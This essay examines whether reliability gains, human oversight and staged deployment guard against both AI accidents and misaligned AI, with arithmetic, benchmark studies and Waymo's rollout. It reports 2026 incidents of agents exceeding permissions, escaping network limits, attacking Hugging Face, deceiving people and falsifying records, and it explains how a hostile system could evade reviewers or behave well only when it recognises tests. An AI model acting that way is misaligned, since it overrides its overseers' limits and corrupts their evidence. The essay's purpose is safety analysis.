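These improvements help against both risks only if the system is not working against people. A system can be reliable or unreliable whether or not it is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers and users intend.

| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Unreliable** | Causes accidents, such as a hospital program that sometimes misreads a dose | Pursues the wrong goal erratically, so many of its attempts fail and people may notice |
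| **Reliable** | Does what people want, nearly every time | Pursues the wrong goal steadily and finishes long plans |

Making an aligned system more reliable prevents accidents, but making a misaligned system more reliable removes the failures that had been protecting people, as Rabanser and colleagues warn in their impact statement. Amodei and colleagues made a similar point in 2016, writing that an agent that consistently follows a bad policy may do more harm than one that acts at random.

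A rough calculation shows how much depends on the chance of misalignment. Suppose a job takes ten steps and any error ruins it. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of finishing from 35% to 90%, a gain of about 55 percentage points. Let *A* be the loss when an aligned system ruins a job, *H* the harm when a misaligned system finishes a plan of its own, and *q* the chance that the system is misaligned. The improvement saves 0.55 × (1 − *q*)*A* on average and adds 0.55 × *qH* in harm, so it is worthwhile only if

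q / (1 − q) < A / H.

The size of the improvement cancels out. If a finished hostile plan would do 1,000 times as much harm as a ruined job, the improvement is worthwhile only if the chance of misalignment is below about one in 1,000. For a coding agent that merely cheats on its tests, *H* is small and making it more reliable is almost certainly worthwhile. For a system that could disable a country's hospitals, the same improvement could do more harm than good unless its developers had very good evidence that it was aligned.

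The calculation assumes that work on reliability leaves *q* unchanged, which is too pessimistic for some kinds of work. Better methods for catching reward hacking, for example, reduce both accidents and misalignment. The calculation also treats reliability as a single quality. Rabanser and colleagues include compliance with rules in their definition, and an agent that reliably stayed off other companies' servers would have been no danger to Hugging Face, whatever its goals. July's agents reliably pursued a score but did not reliably stay within limits. Engineers who want to reduce both risks should therefore ask which kind of reliability they are improving.

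### A climb to Armageddon?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, make a more sweeping argument against safety measures. The three philosophers imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would not prevent the fall, but it would let her climb higher first, so it would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

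1. AI will fail badly at some point. A failure, in their sense, is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it comes.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make things worse.
5. So people should not add safety measures to AI.

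Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, in which an apparently sound argument leads to a conclusion that is hard to believe. They do not object to sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel does not become more dangerous over time. They consider three kinds of reply to the argument.

Optimists reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, such as regulators and off switches. Near-perfect safety also requires very fine control, whereas great power can do damage even when used at random. If AI strengthens both attack and defence, the balance between them will fluctuate, and a brief advantage for attack could be enough to cause disaster.

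A second group, whom Cappelen and colleagues call mitigators, accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nets depend on fallible people too, and that mitigation might make the timing of failures more variable. Suppose damage grows with the square of the number of years before failure, so a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If the failure is instead equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the average date is the same, but the average damage rises to (25 + 225)/2 = 125.

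Holists also consider what happens after the first failure. Some think people would learn from it, and others think AI's benefits would outweigh it. Still others argue that if disaster is coming anyway, people should at least prevent smaller harms before then. Cappelen and colleagues call the benefits speculative and accept that the last case is complicated. They answer the argument about learning with a climbing analogy, saying that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb. This reply is weak because it assumes that climbers don't change how they climb after a fall, which is the point in dispute.

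The whole argument depends on failure being certain. If the risk of failure is 1% every year forever, failure is certain eventually, and the chance of avoiding it for a century is only 37%. But if better safeguards halve the annual risk every ten years, the chance of never failing is about 82%. Cappelen and colleagues could answer that human fallibility keeps the risk from falling below some floor. If the risk falls at the same rate until it reaches a floor of one in 100,000 a year, failure is again certain eventually, but the chance of avoiding it for the next 10,000 years is still about 74%, and a great many people could live well in that time.

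When failure is uncertain, the argument depends on how likely and how deadly it is. Suppose that without a safety measure there is a 90% chance of a failure that kills 10,000 people, an average of 9,000 deaths. The measure halves the chance but delays any failure until AI is more powerful, which makes the failure deadlier. If the later failure would kill 15,000, the average falls to 6,750 and the measure is worth having. If it would kill 30,000, the average rises to 13,500 and the measure does more harm than good, as the philosophers argue. AI's power could easily more than double during the delay, so this version of the argument deserves to be taken seriously.

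Unlike the doomed climber, people can also stop, in this case by not making AI more powerful. Delaying the first failure makes it worse only if AI keeps becoming more powerful in the meantime. Cappelen and colleagues list a decision not to build extremely powerful AI among the replies that deserve more study.

Their argument works best against measures that hide small failures and leave the causes of large ones in place. Penalising visible cheating is such a measure if Christiano is right that it sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly. The argument works much less well against measures that Cappelen and colleagues compare to handles fixed to a cliff, which make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down. Narrow permissions for agents fit this description.

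### When a safety score measures capability

Without good tests, it is hard to tell which measures reduce either risk, and *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) raised doubts about the tests. The study combined the results of 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked whether popular safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 100% means an identical order, and a negative one means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

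| Safety property | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Low calibration error (compared with accuracy) | 20% |
| Resisting "jailbreaks", prompts designed to defeat safeguards (three tests) | −28% to −43% |
| Not flattering the user by repeating their opinion | −67% |
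| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, get a higher safety score and advertise it as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing. Users who wanted fewer false answers would still benefit, but that improvement would have come with greater capability anyway, and the higher score would be little evidence of whether people could control the model.

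The formula used to measure reliability can make a large difference. The Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's confidence is, averages the squared gap between confidence and result. Suppose one agent is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always reports 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, and neither agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Yet the first has a Brier error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between Brier scores and accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues use a Brier score for one third of their overall reliability score, so some of the modest gain they measured may reflect greater accuracy.

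Later researchers used the same method and found a different problem, which is that a model's score on one safety benchmark is often a poor guide to its score on another. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused benchmarks that had not tracked capability and found that most barely correlated with one another, except for the three jailbreak tests. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and Shang (2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for agents. Three of these ranked the same 18 models differently. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues detected no link between those three safety scores and success at ordinary tasks. However, with about 18 models, a correlation weaker than roughly 0.47 would usually miss statistical significance, so they could have overlooked a moderate one.

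*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found the same pattern more widely. Tests of a given capability mostly agreed with one another, while tests of refusal or bias often did not. Safety may have many separate parts, so this disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad. But a company that reports a single safety score has probably measured only one of those parts.

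It is also somewhat unclear what a safety score should measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a tester could judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, because GPT-2 could not help anyone design a weapon. But GPT-5 makes far fewer mistakes, so which is safer depends on whether the tester is worried about accidents or dangerous abilities.

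### More reliable, so more widely used

People also use AI more when it is more reliable. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni wrote in 1994 that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe, and Russell and colleagues quoted them to encourage research. But credible safety also removes an obstacle to deployment. The 2015 letter described a cycle in which small improvements in performance are worth large sums and attract more investment. Cappelen and colleagues fear that AI that seems safe will attract funding in the same way, bringing disaster sooner.

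Wider use can cancel out the benefit of greater reliability. If an agent's error rate falls to a fifth but its owner gives it ten times as much work, the number of errors doubles. Greater trust can have the same effect even if the workload stays the same. Suppose an agent makes ten errors in every 1,000 jobs and an attentive reviewer catches nine of them, so one gets through. If the agent improves to five errors but the reviewer relaxes and catches only two, three get through.

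It is unclear how often this happens. Companies that limit agents to a few steps because the agents are unreliable would probably allow more steps if reliability improved, but that might do more good than harm. Commercial aviation grew greatly as it became safer, and few people regret that growth. Rabanser and colleagues hope that companies will require minimum scores before releasing an agent, but they also warn that developers could game the metrics or use good scores to justify premature deployment.

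### A test for shared remedies

One way to test whether a remedy addresses both concerns is to ask whether it would still help if the system were trying to do what the remedy is meant to prevent.

| Remedy | If the system makes honest mistakes | If a capable system pursues the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing tasks more consistently | Helps | Makes things worse |
| The system's own statement of confidence | Helps, if calibrated | Helps little, because the system could misreport it |
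| A separate detector for unfamiliar conditions | Helps | Helps, unless the system learns to evade it |
| Resistance to planted instructions | Helps | Protects monitors and makes other agents harder to recruit, but does not change the system's own goal |
| Software proven free of certain bugs | Helps | Helps, because there are fewer flaws to exploit |
| Removing bias from training data | Helps | Makes little difference |
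| Not resisting shutdown | Makes a confused agent easier to stop | Helps |

Researchers could test experimentally whether a remedy reduces both risks. They would run an ordinary agent and a second agent, deliberately trained to pursue a forbidden goal, in a sealed environment with and without the remedy. They would count how often the ordinary agent caused accidents and how often the other achieved its forbidden goal. A remedy that addressed both concerns would lower both numbers. One that cut accidents from ten to two in every 1,000 jobs but raised forbidden successes from 30 to 60 would reduce the risk from unreliable AI while worsening the superintelligence risk.

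The researchers would also need to compare agents of equal general capability. Otherwise, they might credit the remedy with an improvement that came from a better model, which would be safetywashing. They should then multiply both results by how much work people would give the agent once it had passed. The hardest part would be making the second agent realistic, because a goal that researchers plant on purpose may be easier to detect and block than one that arises by accident in training.

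## Do oversight and staged deployment work against both risks?

Human oversight and staged deployment limit the damage an AI system can do without changing the system itself. In human oversight, a person checks the system's work or approves its actions. In staged deployment, a developer gradually expands who can use the system, what it may do or where it is used, and each step depends on the results so far. Neither safeguard requires knowing whether a failure would be a mistake or a hostile act, which helps explain why people with very different fears propose them.

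### People who check machines

*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to an automated system even when there are signs that it is wrong. It causes errors of omission, such as a pilot overlooking a failing engine because no warning light came on, and errors of commission, such as a nurse giving the wrong dose because a program recommended it.

Many governments nevertheless rely on a human check. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms public agencies use, and concluded that people cannot do the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty tools, and that they let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the results. Working conditions add to the problem. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025)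 relays his example of Gmail's spam-protection overseers, who have many cases to review and little time for each.

Experiments in medicine show how strong the bias can be. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 45%. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI critically. Half of them saw advice from ChatGPT with errors planted in three of six cases. Their diagnoses scored 73% on average, against 85% for doctors who saw advice without the errors. Experience and training both seem to help, but neither comes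 close to eliminating the bias.

Some of this deference is reasonable, because checking a good system is tedious and rarely turns up an error. If each check takes five minutes and the system is wrong once in 100 cases, a reviewer finds at most one error per working day. If the system improves to one error in 1,000, the reviewer finds one every two weeks, so staying alert for the remaining mistakes gets harder as the system becomes more reliable.

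Green would replace the lone reviewer with "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Airport scanners already produce this kind of evidence by sometimes adding a fake weapon to the image of a bag, which keeps staff alert and measures how many weapons they miss. A company could similarly plant errors in an AI agent's work. If reviewers caught only 60 of 100 planted errors, the company would know not to rely on them to catch a mistaken order to delete a database.

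### Work that people cannot judge

In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that expert commentators at first thought was a mistake. It turned out to be one of the best moves of the game. A human overseer with a veto might well have blocked it. After a few such wrong vetoes, the overseer would reasonably stop using the veto, and would then fail to block a real mistake.

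In Go, the final score shows who was right. Much of the work people might give a superintelligence, such as designing an economic policy or its own successor, has no such score, or has one that arrives too late. But some work remains easy to check however clever its source. For example, a computer can verify each step of a formal mathematical proof, even if no human could have found it.

Oversight is even harder when the AI system is hostile. A reviewer who catches 90% of random errors might catch none of a hostile system's errors, because the system could learn which kinds the reviewer misses and make only those. Testing the reviewer with planted errors would not reveal this weakness, since the people who plant them tend to think of errors that people can spot.

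AI agents can also produce more work than humans can review. OpenAI's agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files in July, and one person spending a minute on each would need about seven months of full-time work. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, took part in the outside investigation. He semi-jokingly called it a "slop-vestigation" because the team relied so heavily on AI to analyse the records, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). None of the agents alerted a human, and at most six considered it.

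Greenblatt and colleagues tested a partial solution in *AI Control* (2023). They had GPT-4 play a saboteur that tried to hide flaws in the programs it wrote. A weaker model, which they trusted more because it was less capable, picked out suspicious programs for a limited number of human checks. Such methods did substantially better than simple alternatives. The experiment is valuable because it measured oversight against a system trying to defeat it, which tests with random errors cannot do. But the method needs a monitor weak enough to trust and still able to understand the work. There may be no such monitor if the system under review is far more capable than any model people have reason to trust.

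Testing a system before release avoids some of these problems, because testers can take their time and choose tasks whose answers they know. But testing works only if the system behaves the same way after release, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warned that developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

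A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, and if it does, it isn't necessarily scheming. People also drive more carefully during a driving test. But such a change still weakens oversight, because evaluators learn less about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

### How Waymo widened its service

Self-driving cars show both the weakness of human oversight and what staged deployment can achieve. In 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, was looking at her phone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, warns that the monotony of supervising partial automation in ordinary cars also wears down drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

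Waymo also began with safety drivers, but it aimed to make them unnecessary. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the project started in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The service reached San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and a small service started in Austin in 2024. Waymo still expands in small steps. When it added Las Vegas airport in October 2026, it opened the route to its existing riders in the city and said it would admit others gradually, within a service area of 24 square miles.

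Waymo publishes its crash record alongside an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or suffered a serious injury | about 58 | about 3 |
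| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 |
| Someone reported an injury | about 1,024 | about 183 |

A company's figures about its own safety should be checked by outsiders. IIHS researchers did this for Waymo, using federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 that covered about 50 million driverless miles. They counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found that Waymo's rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The reduction ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher, but that figure is based on few miles.

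Before releasing a new version, Waymo assesses it against set criteria and prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable. It also tests its software on simulations of real fatal crashes. Waymo uses this work, not the crash record, to decide whether a version is ready. The crash record then shows whether those judgements were right. A company that copied only the gradual expansion when deploying AI agents would be leaving out the checks before release.

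### Four conditions

Gradual expansion worked for Waymo because its failures were visible, survivable, frequent enough to learn from, and representative of later use. Other AI systems meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Condition | Waymo's cars | An unreliable agent | A superintelligent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent enough to learn from | Yes, since small collisions are common | Yes | Perhaps only for minor failures |
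| Visible | Usually | Often, but a wrong figure can go unnoticed | Not if the system hides them |
| Survivable | Yes, for society as a whole | Yes, if its permissions are narrow | Not if people lose control for good |
| Representative of later use | Fairly | Until the model or its permissions change | Poorly, if it behaves well only while it is weak |

In its first million driverless miles, Waymo had two collisions of the kind that drivers would normally report to the police, and many smaller bumps that its engineers could also study (Waymo, 2023). AI agents also fail often enough to give their developers plenty to study. A superintelligence that made few mistakes would give its makers less, and they might see nothing serious before a catastrophic failure. They could still learn from less capable systems, as many people did from the attack on Hugging Face, provided that the superintelligence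 failed in similar ways.

Crashes are hard to hide because they leave damage and witnesses. American companies have had to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021, but regulators can still get an incomplete picture. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, California suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. According to IIHS, companies also don't have to report how many miles they drive. Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily, but others don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

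AI developers have even weaker duties to report. A California law requires them to disclose "critical" incidents, but NPR reports that OpenAI's incidents this year did not meet the law's threshold. Alexander Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, complained that outsiders rely on developers to investigate thoroughly and report honestly, and that in recent incidents they had done neither. Poor reporting therefore weakens staged deployment even when the agents hide nothing.

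Society can survive a robotaxi's failure because a single car can kill at most several people, and its owner can park the rest of the fleet within hours. The damage an agent does can be similarly limited if it has access only to things its owner can restore. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions made agents' failures easier to recover from without improving the agents themselves. If a superintelligence took control permanently, people would have no chance to apply what they had learned.

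The most difficult condition to meet is that early results represent later use. San Francisco is harder to drive in than suburban Phoenix, but pedestrians, brakes and traffic lights work in much the same way in both. Waymo (2026) reports that its results held up as it added airports and a new city, Atlanta. But the main cities in its record get little snow, so hundreds of millions of good miles are weak evidence of how its cars would drive in a Minneapolis blizzard.

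An agent's record goes out of date much faster than Waymo's. Its developer may replace the underlying model within months, and each customer connects it to different tools. Waymo also pools results from many versions of its software, but its cars do the same job after an update. A new version of an agent may take on jobs that the old one could not attempt.

Staged deployment is harder to rely on for a superintelligence, because people would collect the early results while the system was too weak to take control, when even a hostile system would have reason to behave well. Narrow permissions would make failures survivable, but they would also make the early stages less like the later ones. People who fear superintelligence therefore have good reason to doubt that a long series of successful small steps shows the next one is safe.

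### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of trials, and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If a system fails at rate *p*, its chance of completing *n* independent trials without a failure is about e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. Zero failures in *n* trials therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3/*n*. To show at this confidence that a system fails less than once in a million trials, testers need about three million trials without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 4.7 million trials in all.

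A record with no serious crashes is weak evidence of safety if it covers too few miles. In Waymo's first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, none of its cars had a crash that caused death or serious injury. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/5.4, or about 0.56 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers there have about 0.22, so a car more than twice as dangerous as a human driver could have had the same record. The evidence from Los Angeles is much stronger, because zero such crashes in 67.1 million miles gives an upper limit of about 0.045 per million, less than a third of the human rate of 0.15.

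Waymo could conclude more about Atlanta because it also counted less serious crashes. Crashes with injuries were 86% rarer than for human drivers. That difference was statistically significant because human drivers have enough of these crashes to allow a comparison. Waymo says it still has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles without a death would barely show that the cars were better than average.

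Software makes large numbers easier to reach, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. Three million short trials might take days. But the required number depends on how widely people will use the system. If it will carry out *N* tasks and people will accept a total risk *r* of even one disaster, its failure rate must be below *r*/*N*, so the number of clean trials must be at least

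n = 3N / r.

For a 1% risk, this is 300 trials for every task the system will ever do in real use. No test program for a widely used system could be that large. A company can use this method to show that an agent rarely books the wrong flight, but not that it will never cause a catastrophe. To show that, it would need other evidence, such as a safety case showing that the agent cannot reach anything whose loss would be catastrophic.

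The calculation breaks down completely if the system behaves differently in tests. Let *a* be the chance that the system recognises a trial as a test and therefore behaves well, and let *m* be its failure rate when it does not. The testers then see failures at a rate of (1 − *a*)*m*. After *n* clean trials they can conclude only that

m < 3 / (n(1 − a)).

If the system recognises none of the tests, three million clean trials limit *m* to one in a million. If it recognises a fifth of them, the limit rises to 1.25 in a million, and if it recognises 99.9%, the limit is one in 1,000. If it recognises them all, the trials put no limit on *m*, and running more would not help.

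If tests were otherwise sound, evaluation awareness at the levels researchers have reported would therefore change this sum little. But the true levels may be higher, because researchers usually detect awareness from what a model writes in its reasoning and may miss cases in which it does not mention the test. Models might also recognise the most important tests most easily, since an offer of unguarded control over a power station looks more suspicious than a tax return.

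Testers could make their trials harder to distinguish from real work, for example by using real tools and a live internet connection, but such tests can do real harm. When the UK AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access in July, some of them deceived real people. Monitoring the system in ordinary use solves the problem of realism, which is one of the best arguments for staged deployment, but any failures then happen during real work.

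This problem does not affect mistakes that a system makes whether or not it is being watched. An agent that misreads dates, for example, will misread them in tests too. The 3/*n* rule is therefore a reasonable guide for ordinary unreliability, provided that the trials resemble real use and do not all miss the same kinds of cases.

### What developers did in 2026

The summer's incidents led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" (August 2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own "Path to Astra" (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training exercises for several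 weeks.

OpenAI then released its new model, GPT-6 Astra, in stages. In early September it gave access to a limited set of organisations and restricted the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios's "OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools" (September 2026). Later that month, the company paused almost all training and testing of its most capable models after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites..." (September 2026).

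OpenAI also shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026). Staged deployment worked as it should here, because a poor result stopped the next step. This served both concerns, since neither customers nor people worried about losing control of AI would want an agent that acts outside its task.

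These measures had two weaknesses. A restricted release comes too late to prevent attacks during testing, like those in July, so the first stage has to start inside the laboratory, with limits on what a model can access during training. The companies also decided for themselves when to stop and restart.

Outside evaluators could help with the second weakness. On 12 September Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would embed third-party evaluators to report incidents and track its safety practices, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow. Evaluators inside a company could see failures that never become public. By contrast, the researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face received limited data, and they had no part in examining a separate intrusion that Daniel Kokotajlo considers much more concerning, in which agents compromised some of OpenAI's own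 systems.

What evaluators achieve will depend on what they can see and whether they can publish it without the company's approval. A promise to admit them also doesn't give them the power to stop anything. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had proposed stronger measures. The Decoder reports that he wanted qualified third parties to test models for four dangers, including loss of control, and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw a model. He compared this to American regulators inspecting aircraft before they fly. An inspector with that power would be closer to what Green had in mind than a reviewer who approves an agent's actions one at a time.

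### What both camps can support

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a list of points on which two groups with very different expectations about AI agreed. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had written "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor had written "AI as Normal Technology". Nicholas Carlini brought the two groups together after a workshop where some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

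Both groups thought AI might soon outscore experts on most existing benchmarks but still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. They attributed this to the long tail of rare errors, which a good average score can hide. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned.

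Both groups therefore opposed letting current AI run critical systems on its own, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions. They wanted independent audits during and after training, better protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside safety researchers, and governments with enough expertise to follow what companies are doing. They also agreed that a rapid gain in AI capabilities in secret would be dangerous, though they disagreed about whether one is likely.

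Oversight and staged deployment make failures easier to see and survive, so they are useful whichever group turns out to be right. A rule requiring reports to include the number of runs as well as the number of incidents would also be useful in either case, because ten incidents in 100 runs is a far higher failure rate than ten in 100 million. IIHS wants mileage from every robotaxi company for the same reason.

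The groups disagree about how long such safeguards will last. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment helps but expect other controls to manage AI's effects. Kokotajlo and his co-authors accept this for weaker systems but expect those controls to fail as AI becomes more superhuman, so they think people will have to solve alignment first. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes the same objection at greater length and rejects the idea that governments can set some risks aside as speculative. Yet the group that fears AI more is also more open to eventually giving it important responsibilities, once someone has rigorously shown that it is aligned or adequately controlled.

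A halt to AI development is not among the essay's 11 points of agreement. Both groups did agree that AI's spread through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn about its strengths and weaknesses by using it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures to stay visible and survivable, so in their view a halt would cut off the evidence that makes AI safer. They have also argued that attempts to restrict who can build AI would concentrate power in a few hands. But if the first serious failure beyond some level of capability could not be recovered from, it makes sense to stop before reaching that level, and experience with weaker systems may not show where it is. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma for governments, which may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

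A company also loses less by stopping if its rivals stop too. According to NPR, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote in September that he was optimistic about coordination and that warnings like the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more workable. Such an agreement would need rules for when to stop and when to resume. Under the 3/*n* rule, a long run of clean tests would not justify resuming unless people could also show that the system does not behave differently when it recognises a test.

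The two camps might find it easier to agree on temporary halts with a definite trigger. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and American regulators kept it grounded for 20 months. Few people saw this as hostility to aviation. A similar rule would suit a coding agent that kept deleting databases. For a system that might be able to take control, the trigger would have to be much milder than a crash, such as an agent leaving its test environment or falsifying its records. Agents did both in July, and the camps already disagree about how alarming that was.
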